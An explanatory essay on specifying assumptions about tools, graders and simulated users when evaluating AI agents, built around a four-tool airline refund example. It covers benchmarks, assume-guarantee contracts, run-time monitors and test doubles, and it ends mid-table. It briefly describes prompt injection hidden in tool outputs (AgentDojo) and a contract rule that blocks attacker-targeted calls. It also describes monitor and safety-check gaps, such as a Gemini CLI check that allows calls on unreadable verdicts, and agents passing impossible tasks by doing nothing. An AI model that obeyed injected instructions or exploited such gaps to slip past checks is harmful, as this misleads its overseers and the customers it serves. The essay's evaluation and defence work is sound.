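# Specifying assumptions about external tools and subsystems when evaluating AI agents

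## What an agent evaluation takes for granted about tools

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Many of those actions are calls to tools, which are functions or services outside the model, such as a database interface, a command shell or a search engine. Evaluators give an agent tasks and tools and measure how often it succeeds, which depends partly on software the agent does not control. If a payment service reports a refund that it never made, the customer gets no money even if the agent handled the conversation perfectly. Any evaluation of an agent therefore assumes something about how the tools behave, and its conclusion applies only where that assumption holds.

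A subsystem is any component other than a tool that the result depends on, such as a second model that plays the customer or the program that grades the outcome. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and runs the loop of action and result. The environment is what the tools read and change, such as reservation records in a database or files on a disk. People in the field use these terms loosely. In a January 2026 engineering post, Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" more broadly, for the infrastructure that also runs many tasks at once and records every step.

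### One loop of action and result

Suppose an airline puts an agent on its customer chat and gives it four tools. `read_reservation` returns a booking record, `change_reservation` alters it, `refund` sends money back to the customer, and `search_policy` looks up the airline's rules. `search_policy` uses a learned retriever, a model trained to rank passages by how well they match a query. If the retriever returns a wrong passage, it does so in the same format as a right one, with no error message.

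A customer writes that she wants to fly on Tuesday instead of Monday. Then:

1. The harness assembles the text that the model reads: instructions, descriptions of the four tools, the conversation so far.
2. The model writes a call, `read_reservation` with the booking code K7Q2XD.
3. The harness parses the call and runs it if it fits the declared format.
4. The tool looks up the record and returns it. (A call to `change_reservation` would also alter the database at this point.)
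5. The harness appends the record to the conversation, and the model reads it and picks its next action.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test for customer-service agents, models such a step as a function that takes the current state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns a new state $s'$ and an observation $o$. For the airline, $s$ includes the whole database and $o$ is the few lines that come back. The agent sees only $o$, so it has to infer anything about $s'$ from those lines, and the inference is no more reliable than the tool that produced them.

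Step 3 can determine whether an agent passes a task. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that a strict parser rejects a call with a stray comma, while a permissive parser repairs it and continues. The same model output then fails in one harness and succeeds in another.

### τ-bench

The four-tool airline closely resembles *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark with a retail domain and an airline domain. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which write to the database. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has the airline's rules in its prompt and can take at most 30 actions to resolve the request.

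The database tools are Python functions. Given the same database and the same call, they make the same change and return the same result. Some tools enforce rules and return an error if, for example, the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Others rely on the agent to follow the rules. The airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but the tool can still make the change because, as the policy states, "The API does not check these for the agent".

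Grading happens after the conversation ends. The reward is $r = r_{action} \times r_{output}$, and each factor is 0 or 1. The factor $r_{action}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database the annotators worked out in advance. The factor $r_{output}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as a price. This works only if each task has a single permissible end state, so the annotators ran trials and reworded the customer's script until they saw no ambiguity. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent that skips the customer's confirmation breaks the policy but can still receive the full reward.

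A larger flaw in the grading is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. These tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that such tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks. An agent that does nothing would therefore outscore GPT-4o, the best model in the original paper, which scored 35.2%. The grader is also a subsystem, and treating its score as a measure of skill assumes that the agent left the database unchanged because it recognised the rule.

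The simulated customer needs the same scrutiny. Barres and colleagues, who built the successor to τ-bench, reported a 40% error rate for the simulated customer in the retail domain, with 12% critical errors. In a new telecom domain, where the customer's own tools constrain what it can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

The four-tool airline is in one respect harder to reason about than the one in τ-bench, because the agent has to use a search tool to find the rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain with the same feature, where the agent has to find both the policy and some of its tools in a collection of 698 documents. Claude-4.5-Opus solved 39.69% of those tasks when the right documents were already in its prompt, and between 17.78% and 24.74%, depending on the retrieval method, when it had to search. *T1-Bench* (2026) still uses the original design,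 which pairs a simulated customer with executable tools and deterministic data.

### One transcript, several conclusions

The customer with booking K7Q2XD holds a $240 economy ticket for Monday. She wants to switch to Tuesday's flight, which costs $180, and get the difference back. In the transcript, `search_policy` returns a passage that permits the change and a refund of the difference, and `read_reservation` confirms the cabin and the fare. `change_reservation` and a `refund` of $60 then both return "status: success". The agent tells her that she is on Tuesday's flight and that the money is on its way.

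Suppose the two tools return "success" only after the booking system has committed the change and the payment service has moved the money. Then she has her seat and her $60, and if the policy passage was correct, the transcript is good evidence that the agent completed the task.

Now suppose that "success" means the booking system has queued the request and may still refuse it if the last seat goes. The transcript no longer shows whether the customer will fly on Tuesday. The lines that counted in the agent's favour under the earlier assumption now count against it, because the agent promised her something it had not checked, when one more call to `read_reservation` could have shown whether the change had gone through.

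Or suppose that "success" means only that the function ran, as it does for flight changes in τ-bench, and nobody checked the policy. Then the tool's reply doesn't show that the change was allowed. The only evidence is the passage from `search_policy`, and if the retriever picked a rule that the airline withdrew last year, the airline has paid out $60 it did not owe. Whether that is the agent's failure or the retriever's depends on whether anyone expected the agent to doubt its search results.

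Finally, the evaluator may have replaced both tools with stubs, which return prepared answers. If the stubs return "success" to every well-formed call, the calls don't reserve a seat or move any money, and the transcript is evidence only that the agent made sensible calls in a sensible order.

Checking the final state helps with part of this. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome for the same reason. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks the database will catch a false "success" inside the test. It cannot show that the airline's real `refund` tool reports its results accurately, because the evaluator built the database it checks.

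### Assumptions, conditions, findings and requirements

A tool assumption is a statement of how a tool or subsystem behaves that must hold for the evaluation's conclusion to apply. "`refund` returns success only when the money has moved" is one. Reports of evaluations contain other statements that look much like it, and it pays to keep them apart:

- A test condition is something the evaluator set up. "`refund` was a Python function that wrote to a local copy of the database" is a condition, and anyone with the code can verify it.
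- A finding is something the evaluator measured, for instance that the agent left the right final state in 41 of 50 refund tasks.
- A requirement is something the agent must do, such as reading a reservation again before it confirms a change.

Some sentences are hard to classify because they belong under two headings. "`refund` never times out" may be a fact about the test. But once a manager at the airline takes the 41 out of 50 as a forecast for the live chat, it becomes a claim about the company's payment service, for which the test produced no evidence.

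The less an evaluation assumes about a tool, the more it has to require of the agent. If a tool can falsely report success, the agent has to verify the result. But an evaluation whose tools always report accurately can't show whether the agent's checks would catch a false report, because careful and careless agents end with the same database and the same score.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the input to an agent test includes the tool interfaces and the initial state of the environment as well as the text of the task. They also argue that a broken harness or an ambiguous task may cause a failure even when the agent is capable of the task.

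### Where assumptions differ

Two evaluators can both write "we assume the tools work" and mean quite different things. At least six dimensions are worth separating.

| Dimension | What the evaluator has to settle | A possible assumption for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the results true, and do the effects match the documentation? | `refund` returns success only after the money has moved |
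| Availability and timing | Does the tool answer, and how fast? | Every call returns within two seconds |
| State | What persists between calls and tasks, and who else can alter it? | No human clerk edits the booking during the chat |
| Reach | What can the tool read or change outside the test environment? | `refund` cannot charge or credit a real card |
| Adversity | Does anyone shape the tool's output to mislead the agent? | Nobody has planted instructions in the policy documents |
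| Stability over time | Will the tool behave the same way at the next evaluation? | The retriever and the documents stay the same from March to September |

A tool can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, a policy search may give accurate results but be down every afternoon. A retriever can be fast, harmless and truthful in its output today, but rank passages differently after next month's update.

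τ-bench takes a position on most of these without listing them. Its formal description makes the result of a database call depend on the current database and the call, and on nothing else. That one line rules out random outages and a second clerk who edits the same booking. Even time stands still, since the airline policy fixes the current moment at 15:00 Eastern time on 15 May 2024.

The 2025 checklist from Zhu and colleagues describes other benchmarks that have failed on these dimensions. Rate limits on the sites in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, kept agents from finishing tasks (availability). KernelBench, which tests agents on writing code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could read them (state). In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working because the outside websites had changed (stability).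 The KernelBench error inflates agents' scores, while the rate limits and changed websites make competent agents look incompetent.

### The configuration behind a score

A benchmark score depends on the harness, the simulated customer, the step limit and the task version as well as the model, but people quote it as a property of the model alone. Researchers vary these settings under the same benchmark name. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) capped τ²-bench episodes at 30 turns. *MAD-OPD* (2026) capped them at 300 environment steps, used Claude-4.6-Opus as the customer, and ran a release with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. Comparing the two papers' scores would therefore not compare the models alone. A couple of sentences are enough to report such settings. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the banking domain, gives its benchmark version (1.0.1), its retrieval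 method (BM25, a keyword-matching formula) and its simulated customer (GPT-5.2).

In their 2026 position paper, Zhu and colleagues treat this as a problem of identification. When two models get different scores, the gap may come from the models, the harness, or an environment that changed between tests. A score on the live web therefore depends on both the model and when it was tested. They want evaluators to hold the harness and environment fixed when comparing how much each model contributes, but would leave developers of finished products free to vary both. That seems right for ranking models, but it still applies one set of tool assumptions to every model. An airline with its own payment service would still have to find out whether those assumptions match its own systems.

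An evaluation that doesn't state its assumptions about tools still makes them in its code. One example is pass^k, a reliability measure introduced by Yao and colleagues, which is the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of $k$ independent trials. With $c$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate for one task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so three successes in four trials give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 0.5. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

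The eight-trial figure is a fair measure of how much the agent's own behaviour varies. Only the text that the agent and the simulated customer produce can differ between trials, while the database functions respond exactly as before. A live order system would add timeouts and half-finished writes. Anyone who quotes the figure as the reliability of a deployed agent is therefore assuming that the tools never fail, even though the metric does not state this assumption.

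## Stating an assumption as a contract

"We assume the tools work" is too vague for anyone to check. Programmers have long had a more exact way to describe a single call. They write a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which then holds after it. The notation is $\{P\}\,t\,\{Q\}$: if $P$ holds and $t$ runs, $Q$ holds afterwards. For the airline's `refund` tool, the pair might be:

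- Precondition: the booking exists, and the amount is positive and no larger than what the customer paid.
- Postcondition: the payment service has moved that amount to the customer's card, and the reply contains a confirmation number.

The harness can immediately check the reply for a confirmation number, but it can't verify whether the money has moved, because that information is in the bank's records.

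*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built on such pairs. The harness keeps a table of trusted facts, lets the model call only tools whose preconditions those facts satisfy, and discards any reply that fails the tool's postcondition. This works well for `search_policy`, because discarding a malformed passage keeps it out of the agent's reasoning. It helps much less with `refund`, because discarding the reply doesn't reverse the payment.

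An evaluator usually wants to make a claim about whole conversations, and from the agent's side the roles of the two conditions are reversed. The agent must meet the precondition of `refund` and relies on the postcondition, so the postcondition belongs among the assumptions.

### Assumption and guarantee

A contract for a component is a triple $C = (V, A, G)$. $V$ is the set of variables the component shares with its surroundings. The assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are both sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete run, with the value of every variable at every step. This form goes back to engineering work such as *Contracts for System Design*, a monograph by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues.

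Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define satisfaction in one line. If $M$ is the set of runs that the component can produce, it satisfies the contract when

$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

Every run that meets the assumption must also meet the guarantee. For example, let $A$ be the set of runs in which `refund` returns success only after the money has moved, and $G$ the set in which every customer who is told she has her refund has it. A run counts against the agent only if it is in $A$ but not in $G$, meaning that `refund` never returned success too early but a customer was still misinformed about her refund.

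Under this definition, an agent can satisfy its contract just because its tools violate the assumption. Suppose the airline's payment service puts every refund in a queue and immediately returns "success". Then no run that includes a refund lies in $A$, so no such run can violate the contract. An agent that refunds whatever sum the customer names would satisfy it, but only vacuously. A report that an agent "satisfies its contract" may mean no more than this if nobody has shown that $A$ holds for the tools in question.

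*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) distinguishes a valid implementation, which satisfies $A \Rightarrow G$, from a valid environment, which satisfies $A$. Testing the agent gives evidence about the implementation, but we need separate evidence to determine whether the airline's own tools are a valid environment.

### The refund contract written out

The refund contract might assume that `refund` returns success only when the customer has been paid. Given that, the agent guarantees that it never refunds more than the $60 fare difference, that it never calls `refund` before finding a passage that permits the refund, and that every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets either the money or a refusal.

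Temporal logic adds two symbols to ordinary logic: $\Box$ for "at every step" and $\Diamond$ for "at this step or a later one". With these, the contract becomes

$$A = \Box(\mathit{ok} \rightarrow \mathit{paid})$$

$$G = \Box(\mathit{call} \rightarrow \mathit{amount} \le 60)\ \wedge\ (\neg \mathit{call}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{permit})\ \wedge\ \Box(\mathit{ask} \rightarrow \Diamond(\mathit{paid} \vee \mathit{refused}))$$

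Here $\neg\mathit{call}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{permit}$ means that there is no call until a permitting passage turns up, which may never happen.

Writing the formula down shows that an agent can meet $G$ by refusing every refund, much like the do-nothing agent that passes the impossible tasks in τ-bench. Adding $\Box(\mathit{refused} \rightarrow \mathit{forbid})$, where $\mathit{forbid}$ means that a passage has ruled the refund out, fixes this. To cover a retriever that returns a withdrawn rule, $A$ would also need a clause requiring every passage from `search_policy` to be in force.

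The customer's request, $\mathit{ask}$, is part of the guarantee, although the customer is part of the agent's surroundings. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) explains this by distinguishing assumptions from triggers. An assumption is a condition that the surroundings must supply, while a trigger, such as a refund request, is an event that creates an obligation during the run. If the evaluator moved the request into $A$, the contract would not bind the agent in any conversation where the customer never asked for a refund, so an agent that sent an unrequested $500 would not violate it.

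### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues built a monitor called ContrAgent that checks contracts of this form. It translates each formula into a small automaton that reads the agent's calls and their results one at a time, without using a language model. A contract is IDLE once its assumption has permanently failed, FAIL once its guarantee has permanently failed but its assumption has not, and ACTIVE otherwise. In the paper's refund example, the limit is $42. When the agent proposes a $50 refund, the contract becomes FAIL and the monitor blocks the call before the refund is issued.

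The separate IDLE verdict keeps evaluators from blaming the agent for a broken tool. But the monitor has access only to what passes between the agent and its tools. It can read $\mathit{ok}$ in a reply, but checking $\mathit{paid}$ would require another source, such as a query to the bank.

For a live test, Xiao and colleagues used SOPBench, which checks whether agents follow written operating procedures. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains.

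| Condition | Success on permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted procedure blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's success on permitted tasks fell to 68%, since blocking bad calls doesn't make the agent more capable. The contracts detected only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, and the researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not contain.

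ContrAgent also graded finished runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe by people, it reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 91.8%, against 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 got the right final state in all four trials on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When every trial also had to be free of rule violations, the figure was 0% in every domain. Most of the drop came from a single rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%, so a compliance score depends heavily on which rules go into the contract. These contracts covered 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out rules that depend on facts in the database.

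These results mostly concern the agent's half of the contract, so they are better evidence that a monitor can enforce $G$ than that anyone can establish $A$. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

### Replacing and combining contracts

With contracts, an evaluator can say when a result obtained with one set of tools carries over to another. A contract $(A, G)$ refines $(A', G')$ if it assumes less and guarantees more, that is, if $A \supseteq A'$ and $G \subseteq G'$. Benveniste and colleagues call this dominance. Any component that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original. If the agent never overpays even when `refund` may time out, it never overpays when `refund` always answers. The reverse doesn't follow, so a result from tests with only fast, reliable tools carries over to fewer sets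 of tools.

This holds for guarantees about every run, but not for averages. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of conversations when the tools occasionally time out. That figure mixes good and bad conditions, so the success rate with perfect tools could be higher or, less plausibly, lower.

When two components work together, the guarantee of one can discharge the assumption of the other. Benveniste and colleagues first rewrite each contract so that $G$ also includes every run outside $A$, which changes nothing about which components satisfy it. The combined contract is then

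$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2).$$

For the airline, let $B$ mean that the bank's network is up, $T$ that `refund` reports accurately, and $S$ that the customer has what the agent told her she has. The payment service assumes $B$ and guarantees $T$. The agent assumes $T$ and guarantees $S$. Suppose $B$ holds. If both components keep their contracts, $T$ follows from $B$, so $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both true. If one of them breaks its contract, the second part of the formula for $A$ is true. Either way the combined assumption holds, so the airline only has to ensure $B$. If the payment service guaranteed only that "success" means "queued", $T$ would not follow, and it would remain an assumption that no component guarantees.

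Two reasonable contracts can also be incompatible. Suppose the agent repeats a refund request after a timeout, assuming that the service never pays the same request twice. The service pays every request it receives, assuming that callers never send one twice. If a $60 request times out after the service has paid it, the agent sends it again and the customer receives $120. Both contracts hold vacuously because each component's assumption was false. A test with a local `refund` function that never times out would not reveal the problem.

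### Parts built for an unknown car

Carmakers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Benveniste and colleagues describe how the car and aircraft industries came to buy whole subsystems from suppliers and then found errors late, when they put the subsystems together. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a procedure for parts whose makers don't know which vehicle will use them. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context" and covers it in a clause of Part 10 (ISO, 2012). Typical examples are microcontrollers and communication software.

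ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, describes how supplier and buyer divide the work. The supplier assumes which safety requirements the part will have to meet and develops it to meet them. It also writes down "assumptions of use", conditions the buyer has to fulfil, and puts both lists in a safety manual. The buyer then has to verify that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that the assumptions of use are true in its own system. If either check fails, the part is unsuitable or the buyer has to add safety measures. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook this effort. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) discusses how hard it is in practice to divide the safety work between carmaker, supplier and chip maker.

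An agent that a vendor tested on its own copies of the tools is in much the same position. The manual for the refund agent could contain entries like these:

| Assumption of use | How the airline could confirm it |
|---|---|
| `refund` returns success only after the money has moved | Compare a month of "success" replies with the bank's records |
| The payment service never pays one request twice | Send the same request twice to a test account |
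| `search_policy` returns only rules in force | Search for rules the airline has withdrawn |

The comparison is limited because ZVEI treats a software fault as either violating a safety requirement or not. An agent can fail on some runs even when its tools work perfectly, and the tools may meet the assumption on most days but not all.

### When the assumption holds most of the time

Let $p$ be the probability that $A$ holds in a deployed conversation, and $q$ the probability that the agent succeeds when it does. The evaluation measured $q$. Call the agent's success rate when $A$ fails $r$. Then

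$$\Pr(\text{success}) = pq + (1-p)\,r.$$

If all the tests ran with $A$ true, they give no information about $r$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So

$$pq \;\le\; \Pr(\text{success}) \;\le\; pq + (1-p).$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.90$, overall success lies between 0.855 and 0.905. Out of 1,000 refund conversations, the tools behave as assumed in 950, and the agent gets 855 of those right. It could get anywhere from none to all of the other 50 right.

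The width of this range is $1-p$. Running more tests with tools that meet the contract improves the estimate of $q$ but does not narrow the range. Narrowing it requires making the tools more dependable or testing the agent when they violate the contract. How the assumption fails also suggests which end of the range is more realistic. If `refund` falsely reports success, an agent that never checks will misinform nearly every affected customer, so $r$ is close to 0. If `search_policy` takes five seconds when the contract allows two, $r$ may be close to $q$.

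$p$ refers to a whole conversation. If a conversation contains five calls and each has a 1% chance of breaking the assumption, $p$ is at least 0.95, because the chance that at least one of them breaks it can't exceed the sum of the five chances. The bound also requires $q$ to be accurate for the airline's customers. If the tools fail mostly during storms, when rebookings are hardest, the conversations in which $A$ holds will be easier than average. $q$ is also an estimate, and if an agent succeeds in 41 of 50 test tasks, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, which is larger than the 5 points lost to the tools.

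A probabilistic contract builds such numbers into the contract: when $A$ holds, $G$ holds with at least a stated probability. Work on this goes back at least to *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008). What it adds is a way to combine components whose guarantees are uncertain. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper with three layers of checks: on the plan, on the state of the world and on the physical execution. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, all of them hold together with probability at least

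$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2.$$

If three layers each succeed with probability 0.95, the probability that all three succeed is at least 0.85, even if their failures are related. If someone has measured how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones do, multiplying those rates gives the exact probability. The paper also gives an incorrect lower bound, which adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together. If all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never fail otherwise, this bound is 1.0, but the system is safe only 90% of the time.

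Estimating these probabilities is the hard part. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier steps, so the usual statistics for independent samples don't apply, and a new version of the model requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues would also like a slightly broken assumption to weaken the guarantee slightly instead of voiding it. That requires a measure of how far a run is from the assumed behaviour. The obvious measure for a late reply is the delay in seconds, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a withdrawn refund rule is from the current one.

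### Contracts in working systems

He, Desai and colleagues (2026) use tool contracts to check an agent's plan before the agent calls any tools. In their system, *SOTERIA*, a language model drafts the contracts and policy rules from documents, and people correct them. One airline rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a booking, that none of its flights has been flown. Another requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure.

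The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, and an automatic verifier called Dafny checks every path through it. After each planned call, Dafny assumes that the tool's postcondition holds, so the proof is valid only if the postconditions are true. SOTERIA checks them at run time and aborts the run if one fails, because the plan is no longer verified. Aborting is reasonable, but it can leave a task half finished. If `change_reservation` has already succeeded when `refund` breaks its contract, the customer has been moved to Tuesday's flight but hasn't received her $60.

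He and colleagues report no violations on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four language models, while the baselines complied in at most 93% of cases. Task success was on average 1.7 times that of the best baselines. The success figure is more informative than the perfect compliance, because a monitor that blocks every call that breaks a rule is almost guaranteed to produce full compliance with those rules, whether or not they capture the policy.

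Most deployed agents don't specify contracts this systematically. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. They treated the model as the component that needs a contract, since the surrounding program relies on its reply. One AI agent derived an expected contract from a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, so that it would not copy the programmers' oversights. Another extracted the checks the code actually made. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgements on the results.

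The code ran checks both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites. Yet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints had gaps, and only 5.3% of the call sites satisfied their whole contract. The code often checked the form of a reply but not its meaning. STORM, a research and writing agent, asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is appropriate. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it accepts the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no". In Gemini CLI, an optional safety check allows the proposed tool call when the model's verdict is empty or unreadable, or when the request fails.

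The 5.3% figure is strict because a single missed constraint fails a site, and another team might have drawn up different expected contracts. Weng and colleagues found that 83% of the gaps could not lead to a security problem at run time. They traced the dangerous ones to 60 underlying flaws, of which 38 produced real failures when tested. Small code changes that enforced the missing constraint stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and every variant in 23. The study gives evaluators good reason to read what a check does before counting it as support for an assumption.

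### Tools that resist specification

A sceptic could accept all this for `refund` but object that web search is different, because nobody can write a postcondition for "returns the right pages". The set of right pages is undefined for most queries and changes daily, and a program can't tell a fluent false page from a true one. The studies above offer some support for this objection. Some of the fixes by Weng and colleagues remained partial because they required judging meaning, which pattern matching can't do, and most of the unsafe records that ContrAgent missed in R-Judge also required such judgement.

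The objection shows that a contract cannot be complete, but a partial one can still rule out many failures. For a web search tool, it could require that the call returns within ten seconds or reports an error, that each result includes its URL, and that the tool never submits a form. A program can check each of these requirements during the run.

A contract can also restrict what the agent does with a tool's result, without any claim about whether the result is true. Xiao and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, search results and other tool outputs. Their rule treated any value that first appeared in a tool's output as untrusted. It blocked calls with outside effects, such as sending a message, if the target was untrusted and not on the task's list of legitimate targets. Across recorded runs from 22 models, this cut the share of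 successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The rule had an advantage because its list of legitimate targets came from the benchmark's reference data, and a deployed system would have to get that list some other way. Most of the attacks it missed, such as text that only distracted the agent, involved no malicious tool call.

For the airline, the same approach would let the agent read any page but base a refund only on passages from the airline's own policy collection. The claim would then no longer depend on every web page being trustworthy. It would still depend on the retriever finding the current rule, which no run-time check can confirm. But the airline can have a clerk grade every search in a few hundred conversations. The share of conversations in which the clerk finds no wrong result estimates $p$ for this one assumption.

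## Stubs, recordings, working replicas and live services

A contract for `refund` specifies how the tool should behave, but the evaluator must still decide what runs when the agent calls it. Calls to the real payment service would move real money. With a substitute, the evaluator writes or selects the replies, so part of the contract is true by construction and the test gives no evidence about that part.

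Programmers have long faced the same choice. Gerard Meszaros, in *Test Double*, a chapter of xUnit Test Patterns, compares a component's substitute in a test to a stunt double, who has to resemble the actor only as closely as the scene requires. A stub feeds prepared answers to the code under test. A fake does the real component's work more simply, for example with an in-memory database. A mock checks the calls it receives against the expected ones. Usage varies, and his comparison of terms, *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, includes a textbook that calls a fake a "dummy object".

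Martin Fowler's essay *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) distinguishes state verification, which checks the state after the code runs, from behaviour verification, which checks which calls the code made. τ-bench verifies state by comparing the final database with a goal. A stubbed `refund` has no account to inspect, so the evaluator must check the calls or have the stub keep a list of the refunds it received, as Fowler does with a stand-in for an email service. Checking calls is risky with agents because they can reach the same outcome by different routes. A test that allows only one call to `read_reservation` would fail an agent that reads the booking again to make sure.

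Agent evaluators have four main options: a stub, a recording, a working replica or the live service itself. A recording replays responses that the real tool once gave. A working replica, which Meszaros would call a fake, is a self-hosted program that executes calls and keeps state as the real tool would. Each option commits the evaluator to different assumptions:

| | Correctness | State | Latency | Errors | Unforeseen calls |
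|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | The prepared answers match what the real tool would return | No call changes a later answer | Replies are instant | Only the errors someone wrote in | A default reply is good enough |
| Recording | Old responses are still right | The agent's calls leave the tool in the same state as the recorded ones did | Speed doesn't affect the outcome | Only the errors that occurred that day | The agent makes few of them |
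| Working replica | The replica follows the real tool's rules | Nobody else changes the data | Local speed is close enough | Only the errors someone programmed | The replica implements every function the agent needs |
| Live service | The tool behaves in deployment as it did during the test | Other users' changes don't distort the result | The test days were typical | The test days were typical | The consequences are acceptable |

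A snapshot is a fixed copy of changing content, such as web pages. It falls between a recording and a replica because a search tool runs new queries on it, but the pages stay the same.

The last column matters more for agents than for ordinary software. Meszaros notes that a test double needs to cover only the part of the interface that the test uses. With ordinary software, a programmer can identify that part by reading the code, but an agent picks its calls during the run, so the evaluator can't list them beforehand.

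### Record and replay

A recording starts with a run against the real tools, in which the harness stores every call and its response. In later runs the harness intercepts each call and handles it in four steps:

1. It puts the arguments into a standard form, so that trivial differences such as spacing don't matter.
2. It uses the result as a lookup key.
3. If the key is in the store, it returns the stored response without contacting the tool.
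4. If the key is missing, it applies whatever rule the evaluator has chosen for unmatched calls.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning for several people, stores tool responses and looks them up by the normalised arguments of the call. It contacts the real map, flight and train services only while building the store, so two agents that make identical calls during evaluation get identical responses. *MTA-Agent* (2026) builds a similar store for training a search agent, partly from logs of early training runs, to speed up training and avoid paying for the same call twice.

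Returning the recorded response to each matching call works for a train timetable but can fail for a tool whose answers depend on earlier calls. Suppose the recording contains one call to `read_reservation`, which returned a Monday flight. The agent moves the customer to Tuesday and reads the booking again to check, but the lookup still returns Monday. The agent concludes that the change failed, tells the customer so, and fails the task, whereas an agent that never checked would pass. Replaying the responses in their original order helps if the recorded run also read the booking before and after the change. But then an agent that reads the booking twice before changing it sees the Tuesday flight on the second read and may decide that it has nothing left to do.

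*From Relevance to Validity* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing only read-only calls in its cached runs, which covered 2,400 combinations of task, tool-selection method and model. The paper acknowledges that this evaluates virtual rather than live APIs. The same restriction would exclude `refund` and `change_reservation`, the two airline tools that can do the most damage.

A replay can also reach the real tools by accident. *NovaFabric* (September 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs and reports that the recorder's replay mode substituted stored responses for the model but not for the tools. When the researchers replayed a run containing a remote-login call, the program tried to connect to the actual machine, although a stored response was available. Replaying the airline conversation this way could send the customer a second $60.

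### Calls that nobody recorded

An October paper on the same recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a replay mode that covers some tool calls. By default, the replay ends if the program makes a call with no stored response or leaves a stored response unused. This suits an auditor who wants to reproduce a past run exactly. An evaluator who applied it to a new agent would have to discard every run that took a different route, so the score would cover only the runs that resembled the original.

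*Firefly* (2026) trains and evaluates agents on recorded calls to real APIs. When a simple lookup can't answer a call, a language model examines the most similar recorded calls. If one means the same thing, for example a search that differs only in a plural, the agent gets that recorded response unchanged. If a small detail differs, such as the file format, the model writes a new response based on the recorded ones. If nothing fits, the agent gets an explicit error. Of the responses that reached agents, 78.9% were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs. This figure includes near matches, so a copied response did not necessarily answer the call the agent made.

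The choice of rule can change a verdict in either direction. Suppose a recorded agent searched the policy for "refund fare difference" and then refunded $60. Two new agents depart from this recording. Agent A searches for "money back cheaper flight", which would also lead the real retriever to the right passage. Agent B tries to refund the full $240 fare, which the real `refund` tool would accept because the customer did pay $240. So A should pass and B should fail. Assume the grader adds up the refunds the tool confirms.

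| Rule for unmatched calls | Agent A, reworded search | Agent B, $240 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | Finds no rule, refuses the refund, fails | Rereads the fare, refunds $60, passes |
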